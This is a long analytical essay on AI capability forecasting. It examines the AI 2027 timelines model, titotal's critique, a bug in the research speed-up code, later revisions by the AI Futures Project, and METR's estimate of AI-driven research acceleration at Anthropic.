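Growth in computing power accounts for the other half of progress and isn't sped up in this way, so the overall pace is $(v+1)/2$ times the 2024 rate. Halfway to the milestone, $v$ is 3.06, so AI progresses about twice as fast as it did in 2024.

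Over the whole distance, this cuts the wait to about 52% of what it would otherwise be. With the median inputs, the superexponential curve gives a date at the end of 2026, and the exponential curve gives one in the summer of 2028. The simulation's median with Lifland's inputs, August 2027, falls between the two.

The speed-up also makes the label "exponential" misleading. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the computational physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out that AI's help with research makes even the "exponential" runs superexponential in calendar time. Lifland and Jurkovic later added a note that the label describes growth before accounting for that help.

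### Why the curve becomes infinite

The write-up described the superexponential curve in words and gave no equation, so titotal derived one. Let $H_0$ be the starting horizon, $T_0$ the length of the first doubling, and $\alpha$ the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The doublings take $T_0$, then $T_0(1-\alpha)$, then $T_0(1-\alpha)^2$, and so on. The time needed for $n$ of them is the sum of a geometric series:

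$$t = T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

Solving for the number of doublings gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-\alpha t/T_0)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

The horizon after $n$ doublings is $H_0 \times 2^n$, so

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1-\frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ the exponent is about −6.6. As $t$ approaches $T_0/\alpha$, the bracket approaches zero, and because the exponent is negative, the result goes to infinity. With the model's median inputs this happens after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, in January 2029. For later dates the formula returns meaningless complex numbers. The simulation never reaches that date because it stops each run at the threshold.

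The starting horizon $H_0$ doesn't appear in $T_0/\alpha$, so an AI that began with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as an AI that began with one of 15 minutes. Both would pass any finite threshold, even a trillion years, before that day.

A Reddit user called mambo-12345 tried this in the actual simulation, replacing 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds. According to titotal, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The median inputs show why the two behaved so differently:

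| Starting horizon | Exponential wait for 10 years | Superexponential wait for 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter adds more than 13 years to the wait under exponential growth but only eight months under superexponential growth. The peak of the forecast comes from the superexponential runs, so it hardly moves. The median also depends on the other runs and moves by about eight years. Almost half of Lifland's runs therefore barely depend on the starting data.

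### Should a lower start mean slower doublings?

*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) accepts the algebra but argues that the test should have changed two inputs, not one. In the modellers' view, how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is, not on the date. If doublings get shorter as horizons grow, an AI with a tiny horizon must be on an early, slow part of the curve. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling, so that doubling from 15 minutes still takes 4.5 months.

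This works mathematically, and it changes the forecast enormously. Fifteen minutes is about 36 doublings above 15 nanoseconds. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the doubling that starts at 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, the first must take about 16 years. Reaching 15 minutes would then take about 159 years, before counting any help from AI research, which is a far more sensible forecast for an AI that can do only 15-nanosecond tasks.

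The reply answers the thought experiment well, but the forecast still rests on very little evidence. On the superexponential curve, the time until the horizon becomes infinite is the initial doubling time divided by $\alpha$. METR's data help estimate the doubling time, although 4.5 months was a judgment between faster and slower trends. The 10% for $\alpha$ was a judgment with no stated derivation, and the April model used it in every superexponential run.

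Other values of $\alpha$ would have been easy to defend. At 5%, the median wait for Lifland's threshold is 51 months instead of 37, and at 20% it is 22 months. When Lifland gave $\alpha$ a range in May 2025, the median of the whole forecast moved by only a month, because the range was fairly evenly balanced around the old guess and longer waits in some runs offset shorter ones in others. The small change therefore doesn't show that $\alpha$ is unimportant.

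### The case for superexponential growth

If the data don't determine the shape of the curve, the weight given to superexponential growth has to come from argument. The April write-up suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. It also cited METR's faster recent trend.

A third argument, in a footnote, was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this would make the true trend slower than the graph shows, not faster. If older models sat unreleased for longer, their abilities existed earlier than their release dates suggest, so progress since then has taken more time. Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

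titotal also doubted the claim about skills. Today's AI learns from huge numbers of examples, and there are many more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. An amateur might get through a one-week job by following instructions, whereas a one-year job needs someone with years of experience. As for the recent speed-up, it might be the start of a superexponential curve, but it might also be a one-off gain or a change to a faster exponential.

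In the *Response*, the modellers conceded that the recent speed-up was weak evidence and that their original argument was underdeveloped. They gave two fuller arguments and said they should have put more than 45% weight on superexponential growth.

The first argument is that exponential growth never reaches an infinite time horizon. As METR noted when it introduced the measure, an AI has an infinite 80% horizon if it succeeds at least 80% of the time on every task that expert humans can do, however long the task takes a person. If such an AI ever arrives, growth must at some stage have been faster than exponential.

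An AI could have an infinite horizon without being perfect. Its success rate could fall as tasks lengthen, provided it levels off above 80%. It could also rise, since the modellers allow an AI more time and computing for a longer task. They also considered a third case, in which success drops below 80% only for extraordinarily long tasks, making the horizon vast but finite. They thought this less likely but did not rule it out.

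titotal had objected that an infinite horizon makes little sense, since a human with unlimited time could accomplish a great deal. In the modellers' definition, though, the AI gets more time as well, and the question is only whether it can keep up with the human. That seems a sufficient answer to the objection. What the argument can't do is date the change. Growth could stay exponential until shortly before AI overtakes people at everything, and then turn sharply upwards. The modellers thought a gradual change more likely, but described this as their best guess.

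The second argument is that, on the way to that point, later doublings should need less progress than earlier ones. Very short tasks depend mostly on specialised knowledge. Long projects also require people to plan, divide up the work, and notice and correct mistakes. People use these skills repeatedly in every long project, whatever the subject, so an AI that gets better at them should improve at many long tasks at once.

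It is plausible that each doubling needs less progress than the last, but how much less is a matter of intuition. Lifland made the estimates mentioned earlier, of how hard it is to get from one task length to another, without first working out what they implied for the curve. Comparing the jump from one hour to four hours with the jump from one week to four weeks implied a reduction of about 7% per doubling, and comparing the jump from one week to four weeks with the jump from one year to four years implied 30%.

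By Lifland's own estimates, no single value of $\alpha$ was right, because the curve bent too sharply at short horizons and not sharply enough at long ones. The modellers tried other functions but found none as simple that fitted their intuitions better, so they kept this one for their next model, with a median of 8%. Only two of their requirements for the function, a rough fit to past data and agreement with other trends, involve measurements. The other two were that it become infinite at a finite level of effective compute and that it suit their intuitions.

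### Two curves that fit the same measurements

Even a modeller who is sure that growth is superexponential has to choose among many superexponential curves. titotal showed this by fitting two of them to METR's data. One was the AI 2027 formula, whose three fitted parameters were a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of 0.3855 years and an $\alpha$ of 8.38%. The other, which titotal called "quadexp", has the same starting horizon and two other parameters, which set the number of doublings after $t$ years to $0.1t^2 + 2.17t$. Its doublings also get shorter, but its horizon never becomes infinite.

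titotal found a negligible difference in how well they fit. Calculating some values from the two formulas shows how closely they agree about the past and how quickly they separate afterwards.

| Years from the start, in early 2025 | AI 2027 formula, fitted | Quadexp |
|---|---|---|
| −4.5 | 2.6 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| −2 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 1 | 66 minutes | 46 minutes |
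| 2 | 15 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 | 680 hours | 27 hours |
| 4 | 1.6 million hours | 200 hours |
| 4.6 | infinite | 690 hours |

Over the four and a half years before the start, the curves differ by little more than 10%. This is much less than the uncertainty in METR's measurements, so a forecaster could not have chosen between them using any statistical test on the 2025 data. Four years after the start, one curve gives a horizon of 800 working years and the other a little over one working month.

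The AI 2027 simulation took some inputs from METR's latest horizon and others from the modellers' estimates, and never fitted the whole curve to past measurements. titotal counted nine parameters in the full time-horizon model and about five more in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. If two three-parameter curves can diverge this much, the 11 measurements can't determine nine or more parameters.

### Six curves and their dates

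titotal then drew six curves to show how different assumptions lead to different dates, without endorsing any of them. Each comes with a plausible reason for its shape and, in some cases, for ignoring part of the data.

| Curve | Assumption | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling is 20% shorter, and the earliest measurements don't count | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
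| AI 2027 | Superexponential, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| "New normal" | Exponential at the 2024–25 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Gradual acceleration fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's trend | Exponential at the pace since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| "Last gasp" | Growth levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | Never | Never |

The modellers liked this exercise, writing in the *Response* that the section would have been "very at home on our own blog". They agreed that people can draw many lines through the data and reach different conclusions, but disagreed about how probable the lines were. They thought conceptual arguments made some form of superexponential growth likely, and that it was right to include it even though the data alone couldn't establish it.

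By December 2026, some of the curves look much better than others. The two fastest put the 80% horizon at 1.5 months by the middle of the year, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's October estimate that its agents completed fewer than half of the company's research tasks lasting two to four hours. METR's original trend now looks too slow, since horizons have recently doubled about every four months. That pace is closest to the "new normal" curve. It is less clear whether growth is still accelerating, and the "last gasp" remains possible because growth can look exponential until shortly before it levels off.

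The curve that most readers saw was a seventh one, in a graph on the scenario's website. The graph showed past horizons leading into a steep green line, with the caption that each doubling gets 15% easier. The model used 10%, and titotal found that the line came from neither of the two models. Lifland said the graph was meant only to give a rough sense of the forecast, and later agreed that it did not represent the model's typical runs.

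Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, had meanwhile shared versions of the graph with new measurements added. They pointed out that these were consistent with the forecast, and called this weak evidence. But the line on the graph wasn't the model's output, so a good fit to it was not direct evidence for the model.

### The poor backcast and the bug behind it

A forecaster can also extend the curves backwards from 2025 and compare them with earlier measurements. When titotal did this with Jurkovic's inputs, the superexponential curve fit the historical data badly, and the exponential curve fit better but still not closely.

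The model also backcast the research speed-up poorly. It implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic research only 3% to 30% faster. The model's speed factor also fell below 1 in the past, which makes no sense if 1 means research without help from AI.

Much of the trouble came from a bug. Lifland had meant the extra speed, $v-1$, to grow by a constant proportion over the distance to the milestone. The code applied the constant proportion to $v$ itself. The intended formula was

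$$v = 1 + 0.1 \times \left(\frac{7.5}{0.1}\right)^{x}$$

Both versions of the factor start at 1.1 and end at 8.5, but they differ in between. Halfway to the milestone, the intended factor is 1.87 and the faulty one is 3.06. Extended into the past, the intended factor approaches 1, while the faulty one falls towards zero, which slows past progress to half its 2024 rate.

A rough calculation with Lifland's median inputs shows the effect on the horizon backcast. METR's data put the 80% horizon of GPT-3, released in 2020, at about 2 seconds. About 57 months separate it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its 15 minutes. The two curves give the following times for the same climb:

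| Curve | With the bug | With the bug fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 48 months | 39 months |
| Superexponential | 110 months | 68 months |

The bug made the exponential curve look better and the superexponential curve look much worse. Once it is fixed, the superexponential curve fits better. The *Response* reports the same reversal, but admits the good fit was partly luck, since the modellers hadn't run a backcast before publishing.

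They also caution against relying on the backcast. They doubt that a 2-second horizon for GPT-3 means much, because METR measured the oldest systems with a different kind of task. And if the trend did speed up in 2024, an exponential curve with the new doubling time should miss the earlier data. These points are reasonable, but they are equally reasons to discount a backcast that fits well. The corrected backcast therefore removes an objection to the superexponential curve without providing much support for it.

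### The benchmark fit that stayed outside the simulation

Lifland preferred the benchmarks-and-gaps model, in which the shape of the horizon curve matters less. It begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. The best AI in early 2025 scored about 0.6 on the five tasks used. Lifland and Jurkovic counted a score of 1.5 as mastery, roughly what they thought the best human could average with eight hours per task. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past high scores, assuming a ceiling of about 2, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

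The simulation never used that result. titotal searched the code and found nothing that used the RE-Bench scores. Instead, the forecasters had typed in their own 80% intervals for the date. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026, while the fitted curve's ran from early 2026 to early 2027. titotal first criticized the write-up for omitting these intervals and withdrew the criticism after finding them in a table, but still thought readers would assume the dates came from the fit.

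Lifland told titotal that the fit had informed the estimates. Forecasters can reasonably adjust a fitted curve when they know something it leaves out. The reason given in the write-up was that no new record had appeared in the first quarter of 2025, which is a reason to expect a later date than the fitted one. But Jurkovic's most likely date was in the second half of 2025, earlier than almost all of the fitted range. The modellers later conceded problems with how they had joined the RE-Bench part to the rest.

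From that date the model runs a shorter version of the horizon calculation, with a new starting horizon and a new doubling time. Both are judgment-based estimates about a future AI. The median doubling time falls to about 3 months, partly because growth might be superexponential. As titotal noted, the model applies this reduction to the exponential runs too, even though exponential growth has a constant doubling time.

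The remaining steps are gaps between benchmark tasks and real work. By Lifland's median estimates, the horizon step takes 18 months at the 2024 rate of progress, and six other gaps take 24.5 months in total. One of the six is working without automatic feedback, such as a test that shows whether a program runs correctly.

Lifland estimated this gap by multiplying three guesses. The first was that removing one form of feedback might add 1 to 18 months. The second was a factor of 2 to 10, because that feedback might be only part of the problem. The third was a factor of 10% to 50%, because AI would already have solved much of the problem by then. A chatbot combined these into a range of 0.8 to 45 months, which Lifland accepted because it seemed roughly right. The median was 6 months, while FutureSearch's forecasters put the same gap at 18 months.

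The second model therefore depends less on the growth curve and more on direct guesses. It also keeps the research speed-up, which has a large effect. When titotal ran the original version with Lifland's inputs but without the speed-up, the median date was four years later.

### How far the corrections moved the forecast

The modellers had offered payments for useful criticism, and they gave $500 each to titotal and to another critic, Peter Johnson. Lifland had already revised both models in May 2025, mostly in response to Johnson. The bug that titotal's critique brought to light came on top of that. In the time-horizon model with Lifland's inputs, the main changes were:

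| Change | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Allow for diminishing returns to research | 13 months later |
| Make superexponential growth likelier at longer horizons | 5 months later |
| Add uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | 3 months later |
| Add uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | 1 month later |
| Raise software's starting share from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier |
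| Fix the bug in the research speed-up | 9 months later |

The May changes together moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029. Their separate effects don't add up exactly, partly because each comes from a limited number of random runs. Fixing the bug moved the median further, to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The May revision also moved the median of the benchmarks-and-gaps model from December 2028 to March 2030.

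Revisions to the equations moved the forecast more than two years later, and none of the changes in the table came from a new measurement of what AI could do. The two largest corrections both concerned how much AI would speed up research. The original 80% interval, from October 2025 to 2039, contained the new median, but it covered only uncertainty about the inputs to one set of equations, not the possibility that the equations were wrong.

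In the May version, growth is superexponential from the start in only a quarter of the runs. In most of the others, it starts out exponential and becomes superexponential at some longer horizon, so about 90% of runs can end up on the steeper curve. This revision did not persuade titotal, who saw no reason for the delayed start. Lifland argued that the case for superexponential growth is stronger at long horizons than at short ones. That follows from the point about planning skills, but the probabilities for when growth becomes superexponential are another set of inputs chosen by judgment.

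The modellers described the overall shift as substantial but normal for a young field, and stressed that 30% is still a serious chance. Their response is fair if the claim is only that a superhuman coder might arrive by the end of 2027, which remained plausible after every correction. But the original 55% implied that one would more likely than not arrive by then, and the corrected model no longer supported that. In 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted.

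### What eleven measurements can decide

METR had the same data and chose the simplest curve, arguing that there were too few points to justify anything more complex than an exponential. titotal agreed. A simple curve is less likely to fit noise, but it can still be wrong. The recent acceleration lasted, and a forecast based on the seven-month doubling time since 2019 would have underestimated progress in 2025 and 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic were right to allow for faster growth, but they shouldn't have represented it by a single formula with one fixed value of $\alpha$ and given that formula almost half the weight.

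An argument that growth must eventually be superexponential supports many curves, some of which bend earlier than others, and the dates they imply for a superhuman coder can be many years apart. Spreading the 45% across those curves would have kept the modellers' view of AI while making the forecast less dependent on a number they had barely examined. The forecast would probably have had a wider interval and a less pronounced peak in 2026 and 2027.

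New measurements can help choose between the curves only if they are precise enough to tell them apart. At the end of 2026, titotal's two fitted curves give 80% horizons of about 6 hours and 2.5 hours, a ratio of 2.4. METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a ratio of 13. By early 2028 the curves will differ by a factor of 25, which even a measurement that rough could detect if METR has long enough tasks.

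## What revisions and agreement between models show

The modellers who published the AI 2027 timelines model replaced it in December 2025 and revised their forecasts in April, August and November 2026. The dates moved several years later and then several years earlier. These changes could mean that the forecasts contain little information, or that the modellers were responding to new evidence, as forecasters should. In August the modellers also pointed out that three methods had led them to nearly the same date, which could support the forecasts. To judge how informative the forecasts are, we need to know what caused the revisions and the agreement.

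### Four forecasts in eleven months

The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, simulates three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, and the stage ends with the Automated Coder. In the second, which ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, AI develops research taste, or skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers. Throughout, better AI speeds up research on algorithms, which raises effective compute and so produces better AI.

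The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. The modellers attributed most of the shift to better modelling of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, and said that such changes had moved their views more than new evidence had. The new model's target, the Automated Coder, is also slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder it replaced, so the delay for the same target was probably longer.

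Both lead forecasters then weighed the model against their own opinions. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo had a strong intuition that the Automated Coder was less than five years away, but mostly deferred to the model.

The April revision moved the dates earlier again. According to the AI Futures Project, METR's new task suite and newly tested models both pointed to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon required for the Automated Coder from three years to one.

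A simple exponential gives a rough estimate of how much each change mattered. If the 80% time horizon was one hour at the time, reaching three working years takes about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old pace and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year reduces the 50 months to 44. By this estimate, the new doubling time accounts for 19 of the 25 months saved and the new requirement for 6, so most of the April revision came from measurements, unlike the December revision.

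In August the modellers changed what their forecast dates meant, though the dates themselves hardly changed. They had never settled whether they were forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. They decided that all later forecasts would assume AI progressed as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
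|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

### How much a good forecast should move

Forecasters who use their evidence properly can't predict which way their next revision will go. Anyone who expects to give an event a 60% chance next month already has reason to give it 60% today. Large revisions are still possible, and a standard result in probability shows how large they should be on average. If $p_0$ is the first probability given to an event and $p_T$ the latest, then

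$$E\Big[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\Big] = p_0(1-p_0) - E\big[p_T(1-p_T)\big]$$

The left side adds up the squares of the revisions. The term $p(1-p)$ on the right measures uncertainty, and is 0.25 when the probability is 50% and zero once the answer is known. The formula follows from the rule about unpredictable revisions. If the next forecast equals the present one on average, the expected square of each revision is the expected rise in $p^2$, and those rises add up to the right side.

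Forecasts should therefore move a lot only when they are becoming more certain. With Lifland's inputs, the corrections to the AI 2027 model cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from 55% to about 30%. The November 2026 forecasts imply a chance above 50%. If it is 60%, the squares of the two revisions add up to about 0.15, while uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p) for a probability p, has fallen by less than 0.01.

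This comparison is rough because it mixes model outputs with overall judgments, and because the formula holds only on average, so a good forecaster will sometimes follow such a path. But it fits the first revision, which corrected the equations and reflected no news about AI. Revisions that leave the forecaster as unsure as before suggest that some of the movement in the forecast was error, though frequent revisions alone do not show that a forecast lacks information.

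### The coding-uplift model

The August update tried to reduce the model's dependence on time horizons. The AI Futures Project now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives programmers no help at all, so the quantity that grows is the uplift minus 1. If it doubles every $D$ months, the wait for an uplift of $U$, starting from $u$, is

$$t = D \log_2 \frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

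Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028 when counted from mid-August 2026. The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

| Inputs | Wait in months | Automated Coder arrives |
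|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 42 | March 2030 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound of 1.04 comes from a METR study that found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026, and the 32 is the median requirement in the full AI Futures Model.

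This is a clear improvement on the superexponential curve in the 2025 model, where even an absurdly short starting horizon hardly delayed the milestone. In the new model, a 25-fold cut in the extra speed that AI provides today delays it by almost two years. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32 adds only three and a half months, so the requirement matters much less than it did for time horizons. The model now depends mainly on today's uplift and how fast it is growing, both of which are measurable in principle.

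In practice the measurements are poor. The doubling time relies largely on surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later. Taken literally, these figures mean that the extra speed doubled every two months. The modellers lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the AI used in the later survey, was unusually far above the long-term trend. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly out of respect for two colleagues who felt that growth was slower.

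The modellers expect the staff to overestimate their uplift, but argue that this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration is growing. That is correct if people always exaggerate the extra speed in the same proportion. But the surveys were not quite comparable, because the September figure is a median for people chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, and the later one is a geometric mean. Enthusiasm for a new model could also have increased the exaggeration.

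Others doubted the level as well. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of the small sample, the wording and people's general difficulty in answering such questions accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that if a fourfold uplift applied to all of a person's work, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. It describes this indifference as very unlikely.

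Uplift can also be estimated from output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR put this figure into several standard economic models, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before, and found that researchers were more than twice as productive in every model. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. The result depends on the assumption about the code, since AI can easily write more lines than a job needs.

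A reader who accepts the figure of 1.04 would also have to reject the staff surveys, which are the main evidence for a short doubling time. With 1.04 and a doubling time of 10 months, the wait is more than seven years. The forecast for 2028 therefore depends on trusting the surveys at least partly for both that figure and the doubling time.

### What it means when three methods agree

In the third method in the August update, the modellers relate the leading AI developer's annual revenue to the capabilities of its AI, then guess how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. The model gave similar dates for the Automated Coder whether it used time horizons, coding uplift or revenue. The AI Futures Project called this a somewhat encouraging sign. Kokotajlo thought it was "some reason to be somewhat more confident", and stressed that the inputs were guesses made without first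 working out what dates they would produce.

The strength of that inference depends on whether the methods share their errors. Suppose each method's date has an error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of $n$ dates then has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

If three methods are each typically wrong by 2 years and their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by 1.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically wrong by almost 1.9 years, so the second and third methods add very little accuracy.

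The dates alone aren't enough to tell which case applies. The typical difference between two methods is $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, which is small if the methods are accurate but also if they are wrong in the same way. If each method's typical error $\sigma$ is 2 years and the correlation $\rho$ between their errors is zero, their dates should usually be years apart. If the dates are instead within a few months of each other, that is a reason to look for shared errors as well as a reason for confidence.

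All three methods set the effective compute needed for the Automated Coder, then use the same model of how quickly effective compute will grow. If that growth forecast is wrong, all three dates move together. The methods also draw on the same period of rapid progress in AI coding, which raised time horizons, uplift and revenue at once.

The same people also chose the inputs to every method. A hypothetical version of the revenue method shows how much freedom they had. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the modellers expected a slowdown and used median growth rates of fivefold to sevenfold a year. Suppose an Automated Coder requires 30 times today's revenue. At sevenfold growth, the wait is 21 months, the same as in Kokotajlo's uplift calculation. If it requires 100 times today's revenue and growth is fivefold, the wait is 34 months. All these inputs are defensible, and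 someone who already expects an Automated Coder in 2028 could find the first pair more natural without doing any arithmetic.

Even so, the agreement has some value, because the methods could have disagreed. A revenue forecast of 2045 would have been a good reason to doubt the other two forecasts. It is harder to say how surprising the agreement was. When quantities grow this fast, even very different requirements are met within a few years of each other, so a wide range of guesses would have produced dates in the late 2020s.

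Kokotajlo found further support in comparing real events with the AI 2027 scenario. If events continued at about 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This method at least uses a record of earlier predictions, but it assumes the rest of the scenario is right except for its speed. Kokotajlo also helped write the scenario, so the method isn't independent of his other opinions.

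### Researcher degrees of freedom

Statisticians have studied the same problem in scientific research. Researchers choose which data to exclude, what to control for and which model to fit, a freedom known as researcher degrees of freedom. In *The garden of forking paths* (2013), Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued that these choices can produce misleading results even when researchers are honest and run only one analysis. That one analysis is a weaker test than it appears if different data would have led them to make different choices.

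Kokotajlo made a choice of this sort when he lowered the required time horizon after an impressive model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out. After a disappointing model, he might have kept the requirement at three years or raised it, although the time horizon AI needs before a company can replace its programmers doesn't depend on how good this year's AI is. Watching AI at work is a reasonable way to learn about the requirement, but one impressive model then counts twice, once in the measured trend and again in the lower requirement.

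Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues measured the effect of such choices in *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018). They gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees are more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' estimates of the odds ratio, which is 1 if there is no difference, ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players. Neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences.

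Those teams at least had the same data and a fixed question. Timeline modellers also choose the milestone, the trend to extend and the level of that trend at which they expect the milestone. They often adjust the model's output too. In August, Halstead felt that the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60%.

The modellers write that they may have been subconsciously biased towards values that confirmed their existing views, but that they did their best not to look at the results while choosing the inputs. They name one exception: Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift inputs. Few forecasters disclose this much. Choosing inputs blind prevents people from adjusting them until the date looks right, but it can't remove the opinions they already hold about how close the milestone is. A stronger test would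 be to have a different group set the inputs for each method.

### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

The November revision was based mainly on METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, where they examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They published the results on 5 November, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* followed five days later.

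The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR also repeated the analysis in other reasonable ways and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. This range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval allows for noise in the scores but not for the choice of method. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. To explain the drop, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration is an artefact.

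The index has other weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index might exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated their own speed-up at as much as 12-fold, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

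METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration has less public evidence to support it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it had lasted.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that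 publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster.

The exact number matters in practice because Anthropic plans to have extra security and monitoring in place by the time its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

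### From METR's estimate to 2027

The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's figures is close to $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$, which credits AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. The figure is uncertain. The same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4 across METR's range for the overall acceleration (1.3 to 3), and 1.3 with the estimate for all developers (1.4). If AI caused only half of a doubling, the speed-up would be 1.4.

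A 1.7-fold speed-up of all progress is a much stronger claim than a 1.7-fold coding uplift, because programming is only one part of research, which also needs computing power for experiments. Doubling programmers' speed much less than doubles the pace of progress, so Kokotajlo's August estimate of a twofold coding uplift was compatible with a small overall effect. Kokotajlo forecast the most acceleration of anyone in the group that month, but put the chance of an overall speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4%.

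On the logarithmic score, an outcome with a 4% chance costs a forecaster at least 4.6 bits. A rival who had given it 20% would have scored 2.3 bits better. The modellers say openly that their model was wrong, though they reached no firm conclusion about why. They then used several methods to make new forecasts:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
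| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improvement | Sometime in 2027 |
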